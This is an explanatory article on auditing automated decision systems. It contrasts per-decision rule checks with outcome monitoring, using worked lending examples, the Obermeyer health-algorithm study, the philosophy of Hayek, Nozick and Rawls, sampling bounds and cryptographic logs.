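# Checking Rule Compliance and Monitoring Distributive Outcomes in Deployed Decision Systems

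## What is the difference between checking rules and monitoring outcomes?

Automated decision systems are computer programs that make or recommend decisions about people, such as whether a bank grants a loan, which job applicants a recruiter interviews, or which patients get extra care. They use a record of the person's details, like income, work history or past illness. Many contain a statistical model that predicts something about the person, for example whether a borrower will repay. A regulator, or the organisation that runs the system, can set conditions that every decision must meet. It can also set a target for how loans, jobs or care are distributed across a population.

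An auditor needs case files to check whether decisions met set conditions, but needs counts by group, and sometimes years of follow-up, to check whether a population met a target. Philosophers have long disputed whether a result can be unjust when every step towards it followed fair rules, but the definitions below do not depend on the answer.

### Decision rules and outcome targets

A decision rule is a condition that each decision either satisfies or violates, given the facts recorded for that case. "Refuse any applicant under 18" is a decision rule, and so is "approve when the model's predicted chance of repayment exceeds 90%", although nobody could work out the second one by hand. In *Fairness vs Performance*, Wilms and Heitz (2026) use the term for the whole mapping from a person's recorded features *x* to a decision *D*. The two usages are compatible, because if an organisation has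 committed to a mapping *f*, the condition on each case is that the decision taken equals *f(x)*. A rule check is an audit that tests whether each individual decision obeyed the decision rule.

An outcome target specifies how benefits or burdens must be distributed across a population over a stated period. Outcome monitoring means repeatedly measuring that population to see whether it meets the target. One wrongful refusal is enough to breach a decision rule, but it only adds one to the count for an outcome target, which no single record can meet or miss.

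A target also has to specify a statistic, and the choice can matter a great deal. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, recall the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to score a defendant's risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found racial disparities in the false positive rate, which is the share of non-reoffenders wrongly marked as likely to reoffend. The developer answered that the scores were calibrated, meaning that a given score corresponded to the same risk in each racial group. The two sides disagreed about whether the tool was fair because they had picked different statistics.

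### A lender with one rule

A hypothetical lender decides 20,000 loan applications a year, 16,000 from people in group A and 4,000 from people in group B. It approves applicants whose repayments come to less than 30% of verified income and who have had no default in the past 24 months, and it refuses everyone else. The rule does not use group membership. The lender must approve an applicant with a verified income of 3,000 a month and no recent default if repayments are 840 a month (28% of income), and must refuse the same applicant if they are 930 (31%).

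Incomes differ between the groups, however. Higher-income applicants make up 70% of group A and 55% of group B. In both groups, 70% of higher-income applicants and 10% of lower-income applicants meet the rule. If the lender applies it without error, a year's decisions look like this:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 16,000 | 4,000 |
| Higher-income applicants | 11,200 | 2,200 |
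| Approved among them | 7,840 | 1,540 |
| Lower-income applicants | 4,800 | 1,800 |
| Approved among them | 480 | 180 |
| All approvals | 8,320 | 1,720 |
| Approval rate | 52% | 43% |

Within each income band, the two groups have identical approval rates. The overall nine-point gap comes entirely from the mix of incomes. The share of higher-income applicants is 15 percentage points lower in group B, and a higher-income applicant is 60 percentage points more likely to qualify, so the gap is 0.15 × 0.60 = 0.09.

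Suppose group B is a protected group, meaning that the law restricts unequal treatment based on the trait that defines it, such as sex or race. The usual measure of the gap is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group selected most often. For the lender, it is 43 ÷ 52, or 0.83.

In US practice, an impact ratio below 0.8 conventionally signals possible adverse impact. This four-fifths benchmark is set out in the employee selection guidelines of the EEOC (2024), the US agency that enforces federal law against discrimination at work. The guidelines cover hiring, promotion and other employment decisions, so a lender that adopts the benchmark is using it outside their scope. They treat it as a rule of thumb: a smaller difference can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it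 is based on small numbers. The guidelines were still in force in October 2026, when the EEOC sent a rule withdrawing their interpretive parts for White House review, according to National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026).

Four-fifths of 52% is 41.6%, which for group B means 1,664 approvals. The lender has 1,720, so it clears the benchmark by 56 loans.

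### Single decisions, output statistics and downstream outcomes

Evidence about the lender can come from three levels. The first is a single decision, such as one refusal and the file behind it. The second is output statistics, which an auditor computes from the system's decisions alone, such as approval rates by group and the impact ratio. The third is downstream outcomes, which are the decisions' later effects on people, such as changes in their debt, income or health.

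Writers on auditing make similar distinctions under other names. *Measuring the right thing* (2025) distinguishes functionality audits, which examine the rationale behind decisions; code audits, which review the source code; and impact audits, which study the effects of an algorithm's outputs. Vadlamani and colleagues separate compliance audits from large-scale impact audits, and note that the latter often need longitudinal analysis, which tracks effects over time. Neither scheme matches the three levels exactly. For example, a compliance audit tests whatever the law requires, which may be a condition on each decision or a figure for a whole group.

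Most "bias audits" measure output statistics. New York City's Local Law 144, for example, bars employers from using certain automated hiring tools without a recent bias audit. The *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), lists what an audit must include at minimum. For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor must calculate the selection rate and impact ratio for each sex, each race or ethnicity, and each combination of the two. In the department's worked example, a tool advances 667 of 1,390 men (48%) and 555 of 1,181 women (47%), which gives women an impact ratio of 0.979. For a tool that scores candidates instead, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. The employer must publish the results, but the rule sets no minimum ratio.

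That list doesn't cover whether the tool advanced the right candidates or what happened to any of the candidates afterwards. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected the documents that employers published under the law, which they describe as statistics on how sex and racial groups fare in the hiring process. There is a practical reason for stopping at this level. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) points out that an auditor can compute an impact ratio for a working system without knowing which candidates were in fact suitable (the "true labels"). The same paper calls the ratio limited and misleading as a sole test of fairness.

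New York's approach is common. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, describes the standard practice as choosing one metric, computing it on a test set and comparing the result with a fixed threshold such as four-fifths. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) likewise finds that selection rates, impact ratios and disparity thresholds guide established auditing.

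An output statistic can be the same whether or not the individual decisions were correct. If the lender replaced its rule for group B with a lottery that approved 1,720 of the 4,000 applicants, the approval rate would still be 43% and the impact ratio still 0.83. On average, however, about 980 people who met the rule would be denied a loan and about 980 who failed it would get one. Ferrara describes a more realistic case in which a model favours a group on one feature and penalises it on another. The two biases cancel in the totals, but individuals are still treated differently because of their group.

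Inferring downstream outcomes from output statistics can also mislead. Wilms and Heitz make this precise with a table of benefits, in which each entry is the value to a person of getting decision *i* when their true situation is *j*. For example, a loan has a different value to a borrower who can repay it than to one who cannot. They note that the selection rate is the average benefit in the special case where every approval is worth 1 and every refusal 0, regardless of the person's true situation.

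Two groups can have the same approval rate and still benefit unequally. If both have an approval rate of 50%, a repaid loan counts as +1, a defaulted loan as −2 and a refusal as 0. If 4% of borrowers default in the first group and 10% in the second, the average benefit per applicant is 0.5 × (0.96 − 0.08) = 0.44 in the first and 0.5 × (0.90 − 0.20) = 0.35 in the second. The impact ratio, which compares approval rates, is exactly 1, but the second group gains a fifth less than the first. These averages don't record how the borrowers fared, and they would change if somebody chose other values for repayment, default and refusal. *Measuring the right thing* similarly points out that an assessor can estimate a loan's effect on people's financial position separately from any fairness metric, though the metrics are still needed.

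### Proxies

Records seldom contain what matters most, so systems and auditors rely on proxies. A proxy is a recorded feature that stands in for something else, as the cost of past treatment may stand in for medical need, or a postcode for race. The lender's 30% condition is a proxy for the ability to repay. An applicant who supports relatives on the same salary can meet the condition and still be unable to afford the loan. An auditor checking the rule will not find this problem, because the auditor compares the decision with the record, and the record does not include the applicant's support for relatives.

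A feature can also carry information about group membership without anyone intending it. Group B makes up 20% of the lender's applicants, but 16% of higher-income applicants and 27% of lower-income ones. Removing race or sex from the inputs therefore does not remove all the information about it. In an example from Wilms and Heitz, a system adopted different thresholds for different groups without access to the protected trait. But income is also clearly relevant to whether a person can repay, and Ferrara warns that standard disparity metrics cannot distinguish unjustified bias from differences that a legitimate feature explains. An auditor cannot tell from the 0.83 alone which of the two it reflects.

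### What the lender must show

Three requirements on the lender illustrate the difference. The first is a rule check, which requires every decision in the year to match the 30% and 24-month conditions. The other two are outcome targets. The lender must keep its impact ratio at 0.8 or above over the year, and the gap in over-indebtedness between groups A and B must be narrower five years after application. Both targets concern the population, but they need quite different data because the impact ratio is an output statistic and over-indebtedness is a downstream outcome.

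All three can apply to the same lender at once, and a target can lead the lender to rewrite its rule. Wilms and Heitz prove that, for yes-or-no decisions and a broad class of fairness measures, the rules that best trade off the decision maker's gain against fairness between groups use a separate threshold for each group on the predicted chance of success. Their proof assumes the rule can depend on the protected trait, which the law may not allow. An auditor could still check whether a lender that used such thresholds followed its rule, but that rule would treat the groups differently.

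To check compliance with the rule, the auditor needs the repayments, verified income and date of any default for each decision under examination, all as they stood when the lender decided. The auditor also needs the decision, the version of the rule then in force and, because the rule refers to verified income, the documents behind the income figure. The auditor does not need to know who belongs to which group or wait for later events.

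The impact ratio requires much less information about each person, but it does require their group. The auditor needs the number of applications and approvals in each group over the full year and a settled definition of who counts as an applicant. The auditor also has to report gaps in the group data. DCWP's worked example notes that the calculation leaves out 250 people whose sex or race is unknown. The EEOC tells employers to keep records by sex and by race or ethnic group, and lets those with large numbers of applicants keep them for a suitable sample. The lender's reasons for refusing a particular person do not affect the ratio. Computing it still involves choices about evidence and access, and *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) observes that New York's rules leave many of these to the auditor, including how to interpret the result.

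Checking the over-indebtedness target requires data that the lender does not hold. Someone has to define over-indebtedness, keep the definition fixed for five years, and trace the applicants, probably through credit-bureau records or surveys linked to group membership. This includes applicants whom the lender refused, because a refusal can push a person towards more expensive credit or keep them out of debt altogether. "Narrower" also has to be measured against a counterfactual baseline, which is the distribution that would have arisen without the system or under a named alternative, such as a different lending rule. For people who apply in 2026, the first full result will be available in 2031.

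## If every decision follows the rules, can the overall result still be unjust?

A decision system can pass a rule check and still miss an outcome target, or meet the target while breaking the rule, so neither check can replace the other. Philosophers disagree about whether a missed target is also an injustice, and part of their disagreement is about who intended or could foresee the result.

### Four combinations

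The table gives a case for each combination. The outcome target is the same throughout, an impact ratio of at least 0.8.

| | Target met | Target missed |
|---|---|---|
| Every decision follows the rule | The lender, when 55% of group B's applicants have higher incomes (ratio 0.83) | The same lender, when 52% do (0.79) |
| Some decisions break the rule | A recruiter whose errors cancel out (1.00) | A scoring model that uses sex, race and age (0.08 for sex) |

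The lender approves 70% of higher-income applicants and 10% of lower-income applicants in both groups. If 120 more of group B's 4,000 applicants had lower incomes, the group's higher-income share would fall from 55% to 52%. The lender would then approve 1,456 higher-income and 192 lower-income applicants from group B, for a total of 1,648, or 41.2%. The impact ratio would be 0.79, which is below the benchmark, even though the lender had applied the same rule without error.

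Treating groups identically within each income band produces equal totals only if the groups have the same mix of incomes or if income does not affect the decision.

The recruiter, also hypothetical, has a rule that every applicant who scores at least 60 on a test gets an interview. 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and half of each group have a degree. Scores are distributed identically in all four groups, with 50% of applicants scoring at least 50, 40% at least 60 and 30% at least 70. The software applies the rule correctly to the men and selects 400 of them. For women, it adds ten points for a degree and deducts ten for the lack of one, so women with degrees need only 50 and other women need 70. It selects 250 of the 500 women with degrees and 150 of the 500 without, also 400 in total.

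The recruiter's impact ratio is 1, yet 50 women got interviews against the rule and 50 others missed interviews they should have had. A rule check would find all 100 errors. The auditor would see the problem in the selection rates only if they were split by degree as well as sex.

*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) provides an example for the last cell. Its model, trained on census records, treats an income above $50,000 as the favourable decision and uses sex, race and age among its inputs. On 14,653 test records, women received the favourable decision at 0.078 times the rate of men. Resetting the protected traits to the values of the favoured groups changed 8% of the decisions. If the decision rule bars those traits from affecting the result, the model fails both checks.

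### Equal rates reached on different criteria

A system can judge groups by different criteria even if, unlike the recruiter's software, it makes no wrong decisions. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, describe two hypothetical loan applicants who differ only in their protected group. The model approves both, but it penalises one more heavily for debt and rewards the other more for income. Popoola and Sheppard call this procedural bias.

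If the organisation's decision rule specifies only who must be approved, both decisions comply. If the rule also fixes how much weight debt and income carry, at least one of the decisions breaks it.

Ferrara proposes detecting such differences with Shapley values, which divide a model's prediction into a contribution from each feature. A second model, called an "Equal Treatment Inspector", predicts a person's protected group from those contributions alone. If its predictions are better than chance, Ferrara concludes that the first model treats the groups differently, even if their selection rates are identical.

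The lender would probably fail this demanding test, even though it applies one rule to everybody. Suppose the contributions reveal each applicant's income band. In a sample with equal numbers from both groups, an inspector that guessed "A" for higher incomes and "B" for lower ones would be right 57.5% of the time.

Popoola and Sheppard's definition avoids this result because it requires explanations to have the same distribution across groups only among people with the same task-relevant features. The lender passes if income counts as relevant. They also warn that explanations computed after the fact cannot certify that a model treats groups alike, since developers can deliberately fool common explanation methods, including one based on Shapley values. A negative result from an inspector is therefore weak evidence of equal treatment.

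### A care algorithm that predicted cost

A consistently applied rule can hide a great deal of harm, as one real system shows. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for "high-risk care management" programmes, which give people with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional primary care appointments. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers applied tools of this kind to about 200 million people a year.

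The algorithm used a patient's insurance claims from one year, including diagnoses, medications and costs, to predict the patient's total medical spending in the next. It did not use race as an input. At the hospital in the study, patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically. Doctors received a prompt to consider enrolling their other patients who scored above the 55th percentile.

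The researchers had scores and medical records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015, so they could compare each patient's score with their later costs and their health. The cost predictions were well calibrated. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Accurate cost predictions understated how ill Black patients were because Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues attribute the cost difference to unequal access to care and to the way patients and the health system interact.

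The researchers ran a simulation to estimate the effect on selection. They compared a White patient above the cut-off with a Black patient below it, and swapped them if the Black patient was sicker. They repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally sick. With the cut-off at the 97th percentile, the share of selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

No hospital achieved that increase in practice. The swaps relied on patients' actual conditions, which are not known when a prediction is made. For a more realistic comparison, the researchers trained new models on the same data. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, 21.0% when it predicted avoidable costs, such as emergency visits, and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic conditions.

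The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million commercially insured patients and confirmed the bias. At equal risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. A trial version that predicted a combination of health and cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

An auditor who checked only whether the hospital had applied its cut-off correctly would have missed this, and a standard check of selection rates would have wrongly suggested that White patients might be the disadvantaged group. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample but 17.7% of those above the cut-off, so they qualified about 1.6 times as often as White patients. The impact ratio for White patients was about 0.63, which is below the four-fifths benchmark. The problem became visible only when the researchers compared the health of Black and White patients who had the same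 score.

Someone who favours rule checks could fairly say that the hospital had the wrong rule, and that if the programme was for the sickest patients, it should have ranked them by sickness. Finding that error took health data on the whole population. The doctors who reviewed patients one at a time corrected little of it. The patients they enrolled were 19.2% Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked at random among patients with similar scores.

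### Hayek: only conduct can be unjust

Calling the hospital's distribution biased assumes that a distribution can be wrong in itself. The economist Friedrich Hayek rejected that assumption for markets. Hayek (1982), in *Law, Legislation and Liberty*, sets out the argument in a volume called *The Mirage of Social Justice*, which first appeared in 1976. It can be put in four steps:

1. Only human conduct can be just or unjust, including the conduct of organisations such as governments.
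2. A state of affairs is just or unjust only if somebody is responsible for bringing it about or allowing it.
3. In a market, each person's position results from the choices of many other people, and nobody intended or foresaw the whole distribution.
4. The distribution is therefore neither just nor unjust, although it may be good or bad.

Hayek calls such an arrangement a spontaneous order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Friedrich Hayek* compares it to a language, which has a structure nobody designed. Nobody in a market can guarantee a particular person a particular income, so someone who calls that income unjust has nobody to accuse.

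Hayek's case for judging rules instead of results also rests on the limits of what people know. They do not know most of the facts that determine how an action will affect everyone else, and they do not agree on which effects matter most. General rules let them live together despite this. He adds that a society of all-knowing people would have no use for the concept of justice, because they could judge every action by its known effects.

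One objection to the second step is that even if people don't intend a market distribution, they can see its broad pattern and decide whether to keep the institutions that produce it. Hayek says that people kept market institutions because these improved the prospects of all or most. A critic can ask why results can count in favour of keeping an institution but not against it. Hayek can answer that judging an institution's general effects is different from judging whether one person has too much and another too little. An outcome target fits neither kind of judgment neatly, because it concerns a general pattern but sets that pattern for named groups.

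### Nozick: justice depends on history

Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), argued that nobody can tell whether a distribution is just by looking only at who has what. Under his "historical" principles, justice depends on how people came to hold their property. A holding is just if its owner acquired it justly from nature or received it through a just transfer, and past injustices should be rectified. "Patterned" principles instead require shares to match some characteristic, such as need or merit.

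Nozick's best-known argument against patterns concerns the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain:

1. Start with any distribution that a supporter of patterns considers just.
2. People are then entitled to what they hold, and may spend it as they choose.
3. Over a season, a million people each pay 25 cents extra to watch Chamberlain play, so he gains $250,000.
4. Everyone acted voluntarily with money that was rightfully theirs, so the new distribution is also just, although it no longer fits the pattern.
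5. To preserve the pattern, the state would have to forbid such payments or keep taking the proceeds.

Nozick concluded that a society cannot maintain a pattern of distribution without continual interference in people's lives. The lender faces a small version of this problem if it must keep its impact ratio at 0.8, because it may have to revise its rule whenever the mix of applicants changes, even though neither the lender nor the applicants have done anything wrong.

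The argument depends mostly on the second step. A supporter of patterns can say that the original distribution never gave people an unlimited right to transfer money, just as a salary does not include a right to avoid tax on it. The philosopher G. A. Cohen added in 1977 that the payments affect people who took no part in them, because great wealth gives its owner power over others.

A rule check is also not sufficient under Nozick's principles. A lender's records show that it applied the 30% condition, but not how the two groups came to have different incomes. If past theft or exclusion explains part of the difference, rectification may be due, though someone other than the lender might owe it. To find out, an auditor would need a history that goes back much further than the loan file.

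### Rawls: fair procedures need fair institutions

John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), distinguished three ways in which a procedure can relate to a just result.

Perfect procedural justice has an independent standard for the right result and a procedure certain to reach it. If a group wants equal slices of cake, having the person who cuts take the last slice gives them a reason to cut equally. Imperfect procedural justice also has an independent standard, but no procedure can guarantee the result. A criminal trial should convict only the guilty, but even a properly conducted trial can convict an innocent person. Pure procedural justice has no independent standard. After a series of fair bets, any distribution of the money is fair because the players followed a fair procedure.

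These distinctions help settle when a rule check is enough. The independent standard for extra medical care is need, so the hospital's procedure was imperfect and somebody had to compare its results with need. Lending and hiring are similar, since some applicants can repay or do the job and others cannot. A lottery among equally qualified applicants comes closer to pure procedural justice, so an auditor who confirms that the draw was fair has no further result to inspect.

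For Rawls, pure procedural justice applies to the distribution of income and wealth only if the "basic structure" is just. The basic structure is society's main political, economic and social institutions, such as the constitution and the system of property. If unfair schooling explains why fewer of group B's applicants have higher incomes, the lender cannot show that the overall result is fair by pointing to its even-handed rule.

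This does not mean the lender has to close the gap. Rawls wrote his principles for the basic structure of society and warned that they might not suit private associations. His theory supports monitoring how benefits are distributed across society, but a government could respond through schools or taxes instead of setting a target for each lender. Hayek wrote that his differences with Rawls seemed "more verbal than substantial", and both assessed general rules and institutions before particular people's shares.

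### When one organisation can foresee the distribution

Hayek's third step describes a market, in which nobody controls the result. But a hospital or lender that runs a decision system is an organisation, so its conduct can be just or unjust even on Hayek's account. It also chooses the model and the cut-off. Before using the system, it can run it on past records and count how many people from each group would be selected.

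Hayek exempts a distribution from judgements of justice only when it is not "the intended or foreseen result of somebody's action". A lender that has run the test can roughly foresee how its approvals will be distributed. Hayek also says that distributive justice has meaning within an organisation, and that many market distributions would be "very unjust" if somebody had deliberately allocated them. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Mind the Economy/Justice 84* likewise reads him as saying that an allocation can be unjust if an identifiable agent chose it. On these premises, the distribution produced by a single organisation's decisions can be judged just or unjust.

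Three replies limit this argument. First, foreseeing a result differs from intending it, and in other passages Hayek exempts results that nobody deliberately brought about. Under that wording, a lender that knows about the gap but does not want it could still claim the exemption. Second, the lender chose its 30% condition but not its applicants' incomes, which came from a labour market it does not control. Third, Hayek insists that the means of reaching a just result must themselves be just. Closing the gap with a different threshold for each group might not meet that requirement, and US discrimination law contains a similar dispute about equal treatment.

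The argument is therefore strongest for an organisation's own decisions, such as who enters a care programme, because the organisation can calculate and change them. It is much weaker for over-indebtedness five years after a lending decision, which also depends on other lenders, employers and the applicants themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that outcomes can be unintended to varying degrees, which fits these cases better than classing each as either a planned allocation or a market.

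Measuring a result can also change responsibility for it. The algorithm's manufacturer appears not to have known about the racial gap in health until Obermeyer and colleagues reported it. After confirming the gap on its own data, the manufacturer could no longer call the result unforeseen. Hayek's second step covers people who allow a state of affairs as well as those who cause it, so on his premises outcome monitoring can make somebody responsible for a result that was previously unforeseen.

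### From single decisions to the group gap

If an organisation answers for the distribution of its decisions, it helps to know which decisions produce a gap. Barach's method, published in August 2026, tries to connect the two levels. It divides a model's inputs into "merit" features, such as education, and protected features, such as sex and close proxies for it. For each person, it resets the protected features to the values of the favoured group, leaves everything else alone and calculates the score again. The counterfactual shift is

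Δ = original score − recalculated score.

A shift of −8 means that the protected features lowered the person's score by eight points. If the two scores fall on opposite sides of the cut-off, the method flags the decision. An auditor can run this check by querying the model twice per person, without seeing inside it.

In a linear model, the score is a sum of each feature multiplied by a fixed weight. The merit terms are the same in both calculations, so they cancel out, and the shift becomes

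Δ = Σ *w*(*z* − *β*),

where the sum covers the protected features, *w* is a feature's weight, *z* is the person's value and *β* is the favoured group's value. Averaging Δ within each group and subtracting one average from the other gives the protected features' contribution to the gap in scores. Suppose that group A averages 16 points more than group B, and that the model deducts ten points from everybody in group B directly. The average shifts are 0 and −10. They account for ten points of the gap, and merit features carry the other six.

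So the individual shifts add up to only part of the gap, and the rest can be large. In Barach's census test, reversing every flagged decision raised the impact ratio for women from 0.078 to 0.449, still far below 0.8. In a test on records from COMPAS, the tool for predicting reoffending, the same change raised the ratio for African-American defendants only from 0.645 to 0.703. Barach attributes the remaining gap to merit features that correlate with protected traits, such as education and working hours in the census data.

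The average shift is also a poor guide to the gap in selection rates. The census model had a 17-point gap between men and women, and their average shifts differed by 15.4 points. COMPAS had a larger gap, 27 points, but the average shifts differed by only 1.2 points. A deduction doesn't change the decision for somebody far from the cut-off, so two groups can have the same average shift and very different numbers of changed decisions.

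Some of the reported figures are hard to reconcile with the method. In Barach's worked example, being female, over 40 or from a racial minority each lowers the score. Men already have the favoured value for sex, so their average shift should be zero or negative, but Barach reports +7.5. The example's three deductions add up to 21.5 points, while the measured shift is 38.1. The deductions come from a linear approximation and the shift from the model itself, which may explain part of the difference. Barach trained the audited models for the study, so the results do not show how the method performs on a commercial hiring system.

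The method may still help an auditor decide which files to open first. In the census test, reviewing the 5% of decisions with the largest shifts found 55% of the rejected people who would have succeeded after the reset, compared with 6% when reviewing by group membership. But the same recalculation was used to rank the decisions and to determine who was harmed, so the test cannot identify anyone harmed through a feature on the merit list.

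How the auditor divides features into merit and protected also determines how much of a gap the method attributes to bias. Suppose each of the lender's applicants gets a score equal to the approval rate in their income band, 70 or 10. If income is a merit feature, nothing is reset, so all 20,000 shifts are zero and none of the nine-point gap counts as bias. If the auditor treats income as a proxy for group membership and resets everyone to the higher band, the average shift is −18 in group A and −27 in group B. These averages differ by nine points, so the whole gap counts as bias. The auditor has to decide whether income is a legitimate reason or a proxy before calculating either result.

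## How can an auditor check that decisions followed the rules?

In a rule check, the auditor takes the lender's rule as given, so they don't have to decide whether income is a legitimate reason or a proxy. They work out what each decision should have been under the rule and compare it with what the lender decided. The difficulty depends on what the lender recorded at the time and whether two people would apply the rule the same way.

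### Recomputing a decision

Before taking applications, the lender needs to write its rule precisely enough for somebody else to apply it. "Repayments below 30% of verified income" doesn't specify whether income is before or after tax, or whether a couple applying together counts as one income or two. The lender also needs to give each version of the rule a number and a start date, so that nobody later judges a March decision by a rule that took effect in April.

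The lender then logs each decision at the time it is made. Each entry should contain the decision, the facts and documents behind it, the time and the rule version. If a model produced a score, the entry should also include the score and the exact version of the trained model. The figures must be the ones the lender used that day. If a borrower got a loan in June and defaulted in August, the loan would look like a violation to an auditor who relied on a credit file downloaded in December.

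The auditor draws records at random from the whole log, approvals as well as refusals, and applies the rule again to each one. If the result differs from the lender's decision, the auditor has to trace the cause. An employee may have overridden the software, or someone may have mistyped the income.

Suppose the cause is that the software rounds percentages to whole numbers before comparing them with 30. An applicant with an income of 3,000 and repayments of 890 is at 29.67%, which rounds to 30%, so the software refuses a loan that the rule requires. Once the auditor knows this, they can find everyone else affected by searching the full log for refused applicants between 29.5% and 30%, even if the sample contained only one such case.

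Rerunning the lender's own program would not have exposed this error, because the program would have rounded again and produced the same refusal. A rerun shows only that the decision came from the program. To compare the program with the rule, the auditor needs a separately written version, or invented applications placed just above and below the cut-off. In *Accountable Algorithms*, Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) consider such tests more powerful than watching a program handle its ordinary inputs, because the analyst chooses what to try. As an example of relying on a developer's word instead, they describe a radiation therapy machine that regulators approved based on its manufacturer's claims. A subtle software bug in the machine then caused six accidents and three deaths.

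### Procedural regularity

A rule check tests for what Kroll and colleagues call "procedural regularity". An organisation meets this condition if it makes its decisions under an announced set of rules and applies them consistently. One of their examples is the US State Department's Diversity Visa Lottery, which selects applicants at random. An applicant who loses cannot tell from the result whether the draw was honest.

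Even when the rule is published, people can still wonder whether officials used it in their case. Publishing the source code is of limited help, because most people cannot read it and even experts often fail to predict what a program will do. If the system learned its rule from data, the code shows only the learning method.

Logs have a similar weakness. Kroll and colleagues point out that a published log does not guarantee that the system behaved as recorded, unless outsiders can also see the code, the inputs and the computer's full operating environment. The environment matters because some programs behave differently depending on the time, the hardware or which other files are present.

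An organisation also cannot rely on the people it makes decisions about to check those decisions. Someone who was given a loan in breach of the rules has no reason to complain, and nobody can see a pattern across thousands of decisions from their own file. An independent auditor who can sample from all the files avoids both problems.

Kroll and colleagues treat procedural regularity as a precondition for other checks. There is little point in asking whether a rule discriminates if nobody can establish that it produced the decisions. The standard is modest, and they state that meeting it does not make a rule good policy.

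### What a clean sample shows

Suppose the lender broke its rule in a share *p* of its decisions. The chance that one randomly drawn record is clean is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* records are all clean is about (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If the auditor finds no violations, the 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean sample would turn up only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

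*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

A lender that broke its rule in 1% of cases would pass a check of 299 records with probability 0.99²⁹⁹, or 4.95%. A sample of 299 is the smallest that brings this probability below 5%. So an auditor who finds no violations in 299 records can be 95% confident that the violation rate is below 1%, but the lender could have broken its rule in almost 200 of its 20,000 decisions.

| Clean records | 95% upper bound on the violation rate | Violations still possible among 20,000 |
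|---|---|---|
| 59 | 5% | 1,000 |
| 299 | 1% | 200 |
| 598 | 0.5% | 100 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 20 |

The formula slightly overstates the bound when the auditor draws a large part of the file, as in the last row. No ordinary sample can show that there were no violations. If only one decision broke the rule, the chance of drawing it is *n*/20,000, so the auditor would need 19,000 records to have a 95% chance of finding it.

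A computer can apply the 30% and 24-month conditions to all 20,000 log entries in seconds. Confirming that the logged figures match the payslips and bank statements is slower, because a person has to read the documents. A sensible auditor would therefore recompute every decision and check the documents only for the sample of 299. The 3/*n* bound would then apply to errors in the logged figures.

The bound also applies only to the average violation rate over the whole file. About 60 of 299 randomly drawn records will come from group B, and if all 60 are clean, the auditor can conclude only that the group's violation rate is below 4.9%, or about 195 of its 4,000 decisions. To get the 1% bound for group B, an auditor needs 299 of its records and has to know who belongs to it. The same arithmetic applies to a single branch, or to a version of the software that the lender used for one month.

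One violation in the sample of 299 raises the upper bound to about 1.6%, or roughly 315 decisions. To keep the bound below 1% despite one violation, the auditor would need 473 records. The bound also rises if reviewers miss violations. If they notice only four in five, finding none in 299 records gives an upper bound of 1.25% instead of 1%.

All of this depends on the log being complete, because the auditor cannot sample a decision that the lender never logged. The auditor can look for gaps by comparing the number of entries with the total number of loans paid out and refusal letters sent.

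### Committing to the rule and the log

An auditor may arrive a year after the decisions, which gives the lender time to rewrite its rule to fit them. The lender could prevent suspicion by publishing the rule beforehand, but it may want to keep the rule secret from competitors or from applicants who would tailor their forms to it.

A cryptographic commitment lets the lender fix a rule publicly without revealing it. According to Balan, Learney and Wood (2025), in *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, the commitment must be hiding, so that publishing it reveals nothing about the rule, and binding, so that the lender cannot later open it to show a different rule.

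One common method uses a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of fixed length. Changing one character of the file changes the string, and if the function is secure, nobody knows a practical way to find two files that give the same string. On 1 January, the lender adds a long random number to its rule file, hashes the two together and publishes the result. In December, it gives the auditor the file and the random number, and the auditor recalculates the hash and checks that it matches the published one. Without the random number, an outsider might be able to work out the rule from the published hash. If the file contained only the words "cut-off: 30%", the outsider could hash every cut-off from 1% to 100% and see which one matched.

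The lender can commit to its log in a similar way. Each evening, it hashes that day's entries together with the previous day's hash and publishes the result. Altering a March entry in November would change every hash from March onwards. This protects entries from later tampering, but it doesn't stop the lender from recording a false entry in the first place.

Once the rule and the log are fixed, someone still has to rerun the decisions. *Constrained Policy Optimization for Provably Fair Order Matching* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) discusses two ways to do this for systems that pair buyers with sellers on a financial exchange. Under open replay, the operator publishes the model so that anybody can rerun it, which means the model is no longer confidential. Under permissioned replay, committee members each hold part of a key and must combine their parts to unlock the model, so outsiders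 have to trust the committee.

In the paper's tests, recomputing a disputed result took less than three seconds. The paper is work in progress and concerns trading, where the inputs are orders. Open replay of loan decisions would also require the lender to publish applicants' incomes and defaults, so permissioned replay is more realistic for lending.

### Proving a decision without revealing it

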